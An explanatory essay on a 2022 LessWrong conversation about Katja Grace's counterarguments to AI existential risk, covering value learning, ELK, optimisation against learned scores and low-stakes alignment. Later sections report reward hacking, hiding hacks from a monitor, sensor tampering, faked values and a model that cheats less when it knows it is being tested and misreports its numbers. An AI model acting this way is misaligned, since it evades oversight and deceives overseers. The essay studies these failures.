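# The Erdil–Fernandez conversation about Katja Grace's counterarguments to AI risk

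## The conversation and the post it discusses

In October 2022, Matthew Barnett of the AI forecasting organisation Epoch posted a conversation between Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez to the web forum LessWrong. They discussed Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a long post that sets out the usual argument that advanced AI poses an existential risk (a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future) and then lists the holes she saw in it. Fernandez thought the post was good, although he put the risk far higher than Grace did, while Erdil was less worried than she was but thought her arguments were poor.

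### Who took part, and how far to trust the transcript

Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions, according to the notes to a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*. She published the post on the project's site on 31 August 2022. LessWrong (2022) lists her repost under 14 October, with the second-highest score of any post that month. Barnett's transcript followed later in October.

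Erdil explains at the start that people at Epoch had discussed the post on Slack. Barnett liked it, Erdil and at least one other person did not, and Barnett suggested that Erdil talk to Fernandez, who also liked it. Barnett recorded the conversation but does not speak in it. Fernandez had been reading LessWrong since 2009 and already had a link to Grace's project, AI Impacts. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter summary of interviews that AI Impacts held with optimistic researchers, lists him as a participant in the interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The byline of the LessWrong post includes "Brangus Brangus". This is presumably Fernandez's account, since Erdil remarks in the conversation that his own handle is his real name, but Fernandez's profile now shows only "Ronny Fernandez" and I have no outright confirmation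 from either man.

Barnett made the transcript with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, edited it lightly, and warned that many mistakes might remain, which they do. "Eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe, appears once as "Euclidean latent knowledge", and a "convex combination" of two goals becomes a "convex elimination". Some words are also attributed to the wrong speaker. At one point the transcript gives Fernandez two turns in a row, the first complaining that Grace gives no probabilities and the second defending her. The complaint is almost certainly Erdil's, because the speaker introduces it as another of his problems with the post, and Erdil was the one who had problems with it. Conversely, "I am imagining gods eventually" appears within one of Erdil's turns but only makes sense as Fernandez's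 reply. Barnett also posted the audio, though it lacks the first five lines.

Fernandez did not know during the conversation that Barnett would publish it, though he and Erdil both consented afterwards. He was speaking privately when he gave his numbers and made his harsher remarks, so it would be a mistake to rely on their exact wording.

### Grace's version of the argument

Grace builds what she calls the basic case from three premises. By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

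1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are useful and so worth money, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and systems with some goal-directedness may become more so over time.
2. Their goals will probably be bad, so bad that the outcomes they aim at are worth about as much to humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify a goal that is both useful and safe, or how to make a trained system adopt a chosen goal. Harmful goals that pay off for a while, such as maximising a company's revenue, are easy to find.
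3. Such systems will be able to take control of the future from humans, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power and resources.

Much depends on what "goal-directed" means. In the loose sense, a system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about some outcome. In the strict sense, it is a utility maximiser. It has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, and it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

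The strict sense makes the second premise frightening, because a maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over the outcome, which may be nearly everything. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they conflict when energy runs short and each project needs all of it.

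But no physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is intractable, so Grace describes a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A system far along the spectrum keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. She thinks there may be plenty of room near the thermostat's end for valuable machines, which she calls weak pseudo-agents. Her example is a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of "if X then Y" reflexes, none of which would lead it to look for strange new ways to tidy the house.

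"Coherence arguments" are the main theoretical reason to expect systems to move towards the strict sense. A system with circular preferences has no consistent utility function, so it has some reason to repair them. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always produces coherence. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices an inconsistency involving oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. She concedes that such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones.

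### Her objections

Grace offers sixteen objections in four groups, lettered A to D.

- A (two objections): economic pressure and training may produce only the weaker kinds of goal-directedness, and too slowly or too weakly to cause a disaster.
- B (four): an AI may learn values close enough to human ones, much as image models have learned what faces look like, or may care only about the near future.
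- C (nine): greater intelligence may not be enough to overpower humanity.
- D (one): the same argument would seem to show that corporations will destroy the world.

Group C is the longest and most varied. Its central idea is that humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to shared knowledge and coordination. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, and the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with John von Neumann's help. Grace also points out that humans will have AI tools of their own, that they may refuse to trust AI systems or give them rights, and that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. She does not think all of this favours humans, and guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

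Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. She qualifies even this modest claim, noting that she wrote before reviewing the literature and that some of the gaps can probably be filled.

### The machine-learning background

Both speakers use some technical terms without explaining them. Most of these come up in discussing Grace's comparison with faces, which she illustrates with pictures from a website of computer-generated portraits. Erdil recalls that the site once used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them apart from real photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images.

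A model's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples come from and how often each kind occurs. Training can produce good average performance on that distribution. This guarantees little about performance in rare cases, and less about performance under distribution shift, when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those it trained on.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare or score a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they approve of more likely. Ratings are slow to collect, so developers commonly train a second network to predict them and use it for most of the scoring. Erdil and Fernandez disagree about whether Grace's hopes for learned values amount to relying on RLHF.

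Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In a fast takeoff, one group makes a critical software breakthrough and soon has a single AI far ahead of everything else. In a slow one, many AIs with different goals improve side by side. Erdil thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely, but complains that Grace gives people who expect one no reason to change their minds. This is a little unfair, because she answers two arguments for very rapid growth. The first is that AI will improve AI in a feedback loop. She replies that feedback loops can be slow, since technology already helps to improve technology. The second is that the small difference between ape and human brains produced an enormous difference in ability. She replies that humans may differ from apes largely in their ability to communicate. But Erdil is right that she says little about what would happen if takeoff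 were fast.

### Where the three of them stood

Fernandez puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60 or 70%, "maybe even higher, if I'm being honest", assuming people build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in every area). Erdil says Grace's estimate is about 8%, a figure he got from Barnett, but he does not say whether it also assumes that someone builds such a system. He gives no number of his own but says he is less worried than Grace.

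Erdil also says that if her arguments were all he had, he would be pretty worried. This is consistent with his optimism, because he has other reasons for it. He never gives them, and Fernandez says he would love to hear them some other time. One later clue is *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum user's notes on a debate in which Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to lift US economic growth above 5%, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. But slow progress is not necessarily safe, and the notes do not show what reasons he had in mind in 2022.

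Fernandez's approval makes sense for a similar reason. He reads Grace as writing for people like him, whose estimates of AI risk she thinks are much too high. An argument can be good because it lowers such a reader's estimate somewhat, even if that estimate stays far above the author's.

It is hard to tell how far his estimate should fall, which is the point of the complaint about probabilities. Grace often writes that something may not be true, or does not necessarily follow. Erdil says that on reading "X might not be true" he cannot tell whether to give X a probability of 90% or 10%. The difference is large if the basic case is treated as a chain of three premises, each with a probability given the ones before it. At 90% for each premise, the chain comes to about 73%, slightly above Fernandez's range. At 10% each, it comes to 0.1%. Grace's 8% corresponds to about 43% for each premise, if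 she spread her doubt evenly, and "may not be true" fits all three of these premise probabilities.

The complaint has limits, because someone can show that an argument has a gap without knowing how likely its conclusion is, and Grace mostly set out to show gaps. But she also denies that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, which is a claim about probability. A list of possibilities without probabilities gives a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% little idea of how much to change that estimate.

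The two men discuss only some of the sixteen objections. They begin with D, on corporations, and then spend most of their time on B, because Fernandez considers the sections on values the strongest in the post and Erdil considers them the weakest. C comes up only when they discuss takeoff. They hardly touch A, which matters for the rest of the conversation because Erdil keeps asking whether anyone would trust a learned model enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, meaning a system that searches very hard for whatever scores highest. That question presupposes something close to the strict sense of goal-directedness. If Grace is right that useful machines can stay near the thermostat end of the spectrum, small errors in their values are much less dangerous. Erdil comes closest to this issue late in the conversation, when he says he does not find it very plausible that training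 would produce a simple utility maximiser.

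## Whether AI can learn human values as well as it learns faces

The sections on values that Fernandez liked and Erdil disliked are largely a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a long-standing pessimist about AI. In a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by almost all human values could still be nearly worthless. In his best-known example, a powerful optimiser with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. If the optimiser instead did not value consciousness, it might create a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

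Grace thinks this is the wrong kind of mistake to worry about. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, and she thinks they show little about what happens when the components are slightly off. Human faces are also "fragile" in his sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose, just as a person writing down human values might forget boredom. Networks that learn from many examples don't make this mistake. Almost none of the computer-generated portraits on the website she used are misshapen, although she once saw one with a face of neon green goo.

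This works as a reply to the boredom example, but Yudkowsky sometimes claimed more. He wrote that if you start to mutate a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future falls off rapidly. That is a claim about small errors, and the boredom example doesn't support it. The nose example doesn't refute it either, because no powerful optimiser is remaking the world according to a model of faces.

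Grace uses d for the distance between the values an AI learns and the human values it trained on. She knows of two things that could make d large. First, the AI sees only a finite number of examples, so it will get some things wrong. Second, training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the desired values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. If developers avoid the second problem, she finds it plausible that d is very small. People also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so an AI's errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and more data would reduce those errors.

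d also doesn't have to be zero. Grace compares AI with other people, who would probably still disagree about values after any amount of reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Having an AI with values in this human range decide the long-run future would be no worse for you, on average, than having some other human decide it.

### One number for value distance

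Erdil doubts that a single number for the distance between two sets of values makes sense. He says that if the two sets differ in any material way, there will be some world about which they differ a lot.

Fernandez defines d by imagining that you were God and could choose any possible world, and then that someone with other values were God instead. The value of d is how good your choice is minus how good theirs is, both judged by your values. If U is your utility function, *a* the world you would choose and *b* the world the other agent would choose, then d = U(a) − U(b).

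A small example shows how this behaves. There are three possible worlds, and two agents whose ratings differ from yours.

| World | Your rating | Agent that picks B | Agent that picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Cost to you (d) | – | 1 | 10 |

The agent that picks C agrees with you exactly about A and B, but it causes you ten times as much loss as the agent that has A and B the wrong way round. If you tested both agents only on A and B, you would trust the one that causes the larger loss.

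So a single number can make sense, but more data won't necessarily make it small. More examples reduce an AI's average error on worlds like the ones in the examples. Fernandez's d depends on which world the AI likes best among those it can bring about, and that world may be unlike anything in the data. If the agent that rates C at 12 can't bring it about, it chooses A instead and you lose nothing. When Grace writes that d gets smaller with more data, she must mean something closer to average error. Fernandez's d is the one that matters for a very powerful AI.

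Erdil said that by that version, he would expect d to be very large even between himself and Fernandez. Fernandez agreed, but guessed that it would be even larger between himself and a random person.

This helps Grace in one respect, because her benchmark is other people. If another person's ideal future would lack nearly everything you value, an AI with a large d may be no worse than the alternative. She partly anticipates this when she says that anyone in that position should worry about "more general problems than AI". But it seriously weakens her more hopeful view, in which a large region around your values is also pretty good by your standards and AI can easily reach it. If other humans fall outside that region, an AI that is as close to you as they are falls outside it too. The benchmark also involves another person having total control of the future, which nobody has ever had. People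 with incompatible ideals get along tolerably partly because none of them can impose their ideals on everyone else.

Grace later turned this into an argument for risk, which Grace and Young (2024) call "human non-alignment" in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Their example is a Christian, a utilitarian and a deep ecologist who can all support the same policies today. If AI gave one of them unlimited power, the other two might regard the resulting future as a terrible loss. Grace and Young list two counterarguments: human values might be reasonably similar after long reflection, and the argument applies to anything that empowers humans, not just AI. A large d between people therefore makes an AI's values look less unusual as a threat, but makes decisive control of the future by anyone look more dangerous.

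### Small errors everywhere, or a large error somewhere

Grace also challenged others to describe a utility function close enough to a human one that an AI would have it after a lot of training, yet still disastrous. She couldn't describe one herself. She asked whether the AI would have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein took up the challenge in a reply to her post, after granting that some small differences are indeed harmless. Let U be the true utility function and U′ the one that the AI learned, and suppose that they differ by at most ε in every possible state. Let *a* be the best state according to U, and *b* the best according to U′, which is the one the AI will choose. Then

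U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε

U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

The middle step of the chain holds because the AI prefers *b* to *a*, and the other two hold because the functions never differ by more than ε. So the AI's choice is worse than the best one by at most 2ε. For the agent above that picks B, ε is 1, so you can lose at most 2, and you lose 1. For the agent that picks C, ε is 12, and the resulting bound of 24 is uninformative because no choice can lose you more than 10.

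Training does not guarantee that the learned reward function will be close to the human one "in every possible state". Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an AI that learns from human approval and ends up with a reward function that is basically right in normal situations. The same function gives a high score to a situation in which the AI has hacked all the sensors, so that people believe everything is fine when it isn't. Their answer to Grace's challenge is that a learned function can be close to the human one almost everywhere, and following it could still be a catastrophe.

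They treat disagreements between people as harmless, since all humans would presumably dislike the sensor hacking if they knew about it. This seems hasty, because people can agree about sensor hacking and still want very different things done with the universe, which is why Erdil and Fernandez expected a large d between themselves.

### Judging faces and judging worlds

The speakers at first disagreed sharply about the face analogy. Fernandez said he would trust the face generator to draw a human face even if the whole world depended on it. Erdil replied that this only tested the model on the task it was trained for. They eventually agreed that faces and values differ in how well people can judge the AI's output.

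People judge pictures of faces almost perfectly. An image that looks like a human face to everyone who sees it has succeeded, because looking like a face was the whole task. But a plan or a future can look excellent to everyone who examines it and still be awful. Fernandez's example is checking that a diamond is still in a room, where many failures look exactly like success. He later posted the point under Grace's article, saying that he had known her face argument for at least three years and had never seen a good response to it.

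Neither of them mentions a related difference in the training data. A face generator learns from photographs, which are real examples of what it should produce. Developers have no such examples of good futures. They can only collect people's opinions about which futures are good, and some of those opinions are mistaken.

Fernandez tried to defend the analogy by proposing a network trained to score descriptions of whole worlds. It would give a high score only when people are very confident that a world is good, and a low score when they are confident it is bad, are unsure, or disagree. He said he would be "feeling pretty happy" if the network learned this as well as current models learn faces.

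Erdil first objected that judging even one world would take a person a very long time. Fernandez suggested describing each world as the actual one with some change. But a change that takes one line to describe can have enormous consequences. Erdil's example was altering the geometry of spacetime, which would affect chemistry and electromagnetism. Fernandez replied that such a world would get a low score because nobody knows what it would be like. Erdil then pointed out that the AI could propose worlds that people would be sure about and, as Fernandez added, wrong about.

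That exchange settles the matter, at least for the simple version of the proposal. Lowering a world's score when people are unsure about it protects them from the uncertainty they recognize, but not from their confident mistakes. It may even make those mistakes more of a problem, because a search for high scores will pass over worlds that make people hesitate and keep the ones that fool them completely.

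Erdil's underlying worry comes from a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through a camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, and the AI's internal model of the vault includes the theft. The owners want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They can train it to answer using cases where they already know the truth, but it could answer all of those correctly either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a human watching the footage would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the human is mistaken, and in those cases the humans supply the wrong label. Erdil added that the second method could be easier to learn, because simulating a person may be simpler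 than simulating the world.

Erdil also thought that learning values from examples was essentially the same as RLHF and would fail in the same ways. Fernandez disagreed at first, but when Erdil asked him to name a difference, he decided that the two were the same in the respect that mattered, because a solution to ELK would fix either one.

Fernandez concluded that Grace's post had usefully shifted the problem from the complexity or fragility of human values to ELK. Erdil agreed that complexity was never a problem in itself, since machine learning routinely handles complicated functions, but he insisted that fragility still mattered. He took the point of Yudkowsky's boredom example to be that a powerful optimiser can push a slightly wrong function so far that nobody gets the chance to correct it.

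They were describing two parts of the same failure. In the table, the AI rates C at 12 when its true value is 0. ELK concerns why nobody noticed the wrong rating, and fragility concerns why the true value is 0 and not, say, 9.5, in which case the mistake would have lost only half a point. A disaster requires both an unnoticed error and a large loss. Grace's example of faces is evidence about neither, because people can see what is wrong with a bad face and a bad face does no harm.

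### What later models have added

Grace still found the fragility argument confusing when she spoke to Hear This Idea in 2023. The interviewers brought up old stories in which someone asks a genie to get them to a café as quickly as possible and the genie kills them on the way. She replied that modern AI is more like a genie that has watched you have a good trip to the café many times and then repeats it. She accepted that understanding human values is different from sharing them, and that a system might learn to fake them. But she wasn't sure what it would gain, since training changes the system's internals whether or not people like its behaviour. She also noted that language models reason better when they do it aloud, which suggested to her that they would struggle to keep up a second, hidden train of thought.

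Barnett, who had recorded the original conversation, used GPT-4 to make a stronger case than the comparison with faces allowed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he discussed whether Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now think alignment is easier than they used to. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed to follow directions and keep within moral limits pretty well. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of having predicted that AI would never understand human values, so he added a note at the top denying it. He was claiming that MIRI had expected human values to be very hard to specify, and that GPT-4 came close to being a specification. He treated whether an AI would care about those values as a separate question.

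Some who replied conceded part of this. One wrote that in 2007 "we" had thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely, and had since learned otherwise. Others answered that approximate values were not enough, because the harder a system optimises, the more exact its objective has to be. Values also have no equivalent of the failed predictions that expose a false belief, because an agent can successfully pursue a slightly wrong goal for ever.

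Barnett's evidence refutes the boredom example, at least as a prediction about what trained models leave out. It is weaker against the diamond example, because people tested GPT-4's moral judgement on situations they could describe and assess themselves. A model may correctly classify tampering with a camera as wrong, but if it is given only the footage, it has no evidence that any tampering took place.

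More recent evidence addresses what happens when training rewards whatever looks good. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gains 1 extra point by breaking the rule and loses 10 if caught. Breaking the rule then increases its average reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in ten. Further training can worsen the problem by making the agent better at evading the monitor.

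Google saw something like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety card. The run was small and no production model came out of it. Words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks also became 26% more common, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is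 the likely cause.

The model got better at looking well behaved while its behaviour got somewhat worse, which is a small-scale version of what Erdil expected from training on human approval. This result also weakens the reassurance Grace took from models thinking aloud, although a model can take a shortcut silently without having an elaborate hidden plan.

The newest models cheat less on some tests. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports on a test of 25 scenarios by the AI security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. So developers can push the rate of detected cheating very low, but it is hard to know how much of that improvement is real, because models increasingly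 reason about how they are judged. OpenAI reports a rise in what it calls metagaming, meaning reasoning about how feedback or oversight works, and stresses that this is not harmful in itself.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). These results are tentative, from a couple of days' work. When peralice skimmed some attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers the model said it had used were not the numbers in its code.

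## What happens when a learned model is pushed hard or errs rarely

Erdil has two worries when he asks whether anyone would connect a face model to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser. First, a model can be accurate on typical inputs and still give its highest score to rubbish, so anyone who searches for the highest score finds the rubbish. Second, a model that is nearly always right can still do terrible damage if a single mistake is harmful enough. He moves freely between these worries, but the evidence for each is different, and a good answer to one may not address the other.

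### Searching for the highest score

Erdil's clearest example comes from a talk on protein design he had seen about two years earlier. You train a classifier to predict from a protein's structure whether it has some useful property. Then you keep the classifier fixed and use gradient descent to change the structure, repeatedly making the small alteration that most improves the prediction. According to Erdil, "you just get garbage". The classifier learned from existing proteins, but the search is meant to find a new one.

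His other example is a GAN. If you freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator, the generator eventually finds some defect in the discriminator, and further training only makes it better at exploiting that defect. The images look obviously wrong to a person, but the discriminator can't distinguish them from real ones.

Accuracy on typical cases gives little protection when a model is used to pick the best of many candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly gives an enormous score to one candidate in a million. If you look at 100 random candidates, you have a 0.01% chance of seeing one of these. If you search ten million and keep the top scorer, you have a 99.995% chance of choosing one, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. Jenner and Treutlein's reassuring bound doesn't help here, because it requires the model's errors to be small everywhere.

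When Fernandez asked Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, for his view of Grace's post, Soares made the objection in part of a tweet: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he was happy to grant that AIs can figure out what a face is, but that if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", it doesn't look much like a human face. Fernandez thought this "pretty much killed it". Erdil was pretty sure that the image a discriminator rated highest would not look like a face to us, though he wasn't sure whether anyone had tried.

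### Typical faces and maximal faces

Soares's remark started a long argument in the comments on Grace's post. One commenter thought Soares was confused about how face generators work. A generator turns a list of random numbers, drawn from bell curves centred on zero, into an image. The commenter took the "faciest" image to be the one generated from the most probable list, which is all zeros. They posted the image that StyleGAN2-ADA, a model in the same family as the one that made Grace's portraits, produced from that list, and it showed a normal face.

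Someone else pointed out that the most probable list need not give the most probable image. For an invertible generator g, with x = g(z), the two densities are related by

p(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives. An image therefore becomes less probable wherever g stretches the space around it. The person who raised this expected an ordinary face anyway.

The more serious reply was that a typical example differs from an excellent one. Sampling works for faces because people only want a typical face. The most probable essay, according to a model of essays, is a single word, or the same word repeated to the maximum length if you correct for length. Finding a really good essay requires a measure of quality that stays reliable when a search optimizes against it.

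The StyleGAN2-ADA face supports what Grace actually argued, that learned models don't leave out noses. Another commenter defended her on this ground and added that it wasn't obvious that alignment requires a model that can withstand any amount of searching. But the face isn't evidence that maximising a learned score is safe.

Grace's defenders then suggested that an AI could plan the way diffusion models make pictures. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until a plausible image remains, and a second model can steer the process towards what the user requested. Such a planner would choose futures that are both plausible and good, without ever searching for the highest possible score. The main critic in the thread agreed that staying close to typical examples keeps the images sensible, but objected that it lowers their quality.

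The usual way to write this trade-off in machine learning makes the problem easier to see. Let p be the distribution of typical outputs, r the learned score, and q the distribution the system ends up with. Training maximises

E[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p)

where the first term is the average score under q, KL measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets how much that distance costs. The best q is proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). A plan that is a million times rarer than an ordinary one therefore needs a score about 13.8β higher to become equally likely. The formula applies the same handicap to a plan that is rare because it is brilliant and to one that is rare because it is a trick. A larger β suppresses both, and a smaller β lets both through.

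The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every sort of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when steered towards them. Good futures may likewise be missing from a model's training data, since most of them would probably look very strange to us now. This seems right to me, but how much it matters depends on the job. An AI that writes ordinary software can stay close to its training examples and still be worth a great deal of money, but one that is supposed to do something nobody has ever done has to go beyond them.

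In a third reply, a commenter questioned whether agents maximise their own concepts at all. The commenter said they don't look for the relationship that would most strongly activate their concept "awesome relationship". Someone who values good relationships has no reason to seek an experience that activates the concept without being a good relationship, and would avoid it if they saw it coming. This is a good objection to the idea that an agent's values are a number it tries to increase.

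It works less well when the search happens outside the agent. In many reinforcement learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. Another commenter observed that if people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can drift towards actions that the critic wrongly scores highly. Training keeps whatever scored well, so this can happen without the actor wanting to fool anybody. The same process made unmentioned shortcuts more common in the Google run.

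### What the experiments found

The closest test used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) reports that optimising an image against such a model in the standard way produces noise-like patterns, as Soares and Erdil would have expected. But when the researchers built each image as a sum of layers, at resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers together, they got coherent pictures of what the text described, although nobody had trained CLIP to generate images.

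This gives both sides some support. CLIP has evidently learned far more about how things look than the noise suggests, so a model may have learned a concept even if the input it scores highest is garbage. But the researchers got coherent pictures by changing the search, and they could see which kind of search gave sensible results. Nobody can make that check when the output is a plan whose faults can't be seen.

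Fraunhofer AISEC's *Amplifying The Uncanny* describes an experiment that sounds even closer to Erdil's GAN example, but I wouldn't count it for or against him. The researchers froze StyleGAN's discriminator and kept training the generator against it with the objective reversed, so the generator was trained to make images that the discriminator would classify as fake. The images went from realistic to uncanny to abstract, but given that objective, it is hardly surprising that they looked fake.

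### When errors are cheap

Erdil also worries about rare errors that occur without any search. He imagines a face generator that produces an unrealistic face once in a quadrillion runs. That error does no harm, and the developers can use the bad face to improve the model. But if a model's decisions could have "arbitrarily high cost", the first such error might leave no chance to improve the model. He says good average performance doesn't limit the damage such an error could do.

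He credits the distinction to Paul Christiano, who defines it in *low stakes alignment*. In a low-stakes situation, no handful of decisions matters much, only the system's average behavior over a period far longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. This means, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. When circumstances change, a model may behave badly until retraining on the new cases fixes it, but the total harm is small.

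Christiano also states this formally. Let ρ be the most any single output can change the expected value of the future, k the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from an earlier one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to lose no more than about ρk√T in total compared with an aligned model. Ignoring constant factors, if ρ is 1 and k is 100, the average loss per decision is at most 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. If one decision can destroy everything, ρ is as large as the value of the whole future, and the bound is useless.

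This derivation assumes a perfect objective, and the guarantee has been proved only for problems with convex losses, a class that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks anyway. He also warns that low stakes don't ensure safety, because even if every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny pieces, things could still go badly wrong if people couldn't understand the pieces.

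I think this counts against Erdil's claim that the real obstacle to alignment is the lack of online learning, meaning correction while the system is in use. He thought people could otherwise figure out ways to solve alignment, but retraining only removes errors that somebody notices. When Fernandez replied that the obstacle seemed to him to be ELK, Erdil agreed that "stuff like that" was the obstacle.

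Erdil thought the same distinction was already part of Yudkowsky's boredom example, which he read as a point about high stakes. Read this way, the example is much harder to dismiss by pointing out that modern models have learned the concept of boredom, since any other unnoticed mistake would illustrate the same point.

### One error in a million

Fernandez said he would be "feeling pretty happy" if one shot in a million was a mistake, and Erdil said he would not. If errors are independent and each trial has probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, the chance is 0.1% over a thousand trials and 63% over a million.

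Fernandez was comparing this with his earlier expectation that about 70% of the time someone runs a superintelligence, it will aim for a totally valueless world. One in a million is a huge improvement on that. But he was counting superintelligences, while Erdil was counting decisions. Erdil pictured every world running many superintelligences, many times, on many problems, until eventually something goes wrong.

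They also made different assumptions about how bad one error is. The table keeps the error rate at one in a million and varies the other two numbers.

| Number of trials | Expected errors | Chance of disaster if every error is fatal | Chance if one error in 1,000 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 100% | 63% |

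If a trial is the creation of a superintelligence, and people create a thousand of them, Fernandez is right to be happy even if every error is fatal. But if a trial is a single decision, and AIs make billions of them, whether he is right depends on how many errors are fatal. Neither man estimated that number, so they could have accepted every figure in the table and still disagreed.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent accidents, and AI errors may not be. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so errors may be absent for a long time and then happen everywhere at once. Erdil himself said that a misaligned AI would be doing something consistent from its own point of view. Such an AI might behave well in a million ordinary situations and badly in every situation of one unusual kind. Its error rate in testing would mostly depend on how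 often the testers had come across that kind of situation.

Even when errors are independent, establishing a low error rate takes a lot of testing. A million tests without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about three in a million. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next million decisions.

### Erdil's examples since 2022

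The example of self-driving cars has aged worst. Erdil said that they weren't in use because they weren't reliable enough, and that human drivers were "much, much more reliable". Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since published data on well over 100 million driverless miles. By its count, its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

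When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and held up traffic. This is the sort of failure under distribution shift that Erdil was talking about, and because many cars got stuck at once, it also shows why it is risky to treat errors as independent. But Waymo could suspend its service in the city and resume it afterwards. Driving is dangerous for the people on the road, but for society as a whole it is low-stakes in Christiano's sense, because a company can withdraw the cars and fix them. Waymo's record refutes Erdil's example, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach such reliability when failures can't be fixed afterwards.

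His argument was stronger on the injury filter built by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a language model continue stories without any character being injured. One model wrote a sentence, and a second model, the filter, rejected it if there seemed even a slight chance that it described an injury. Contractors then looked for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers added these to its training data.

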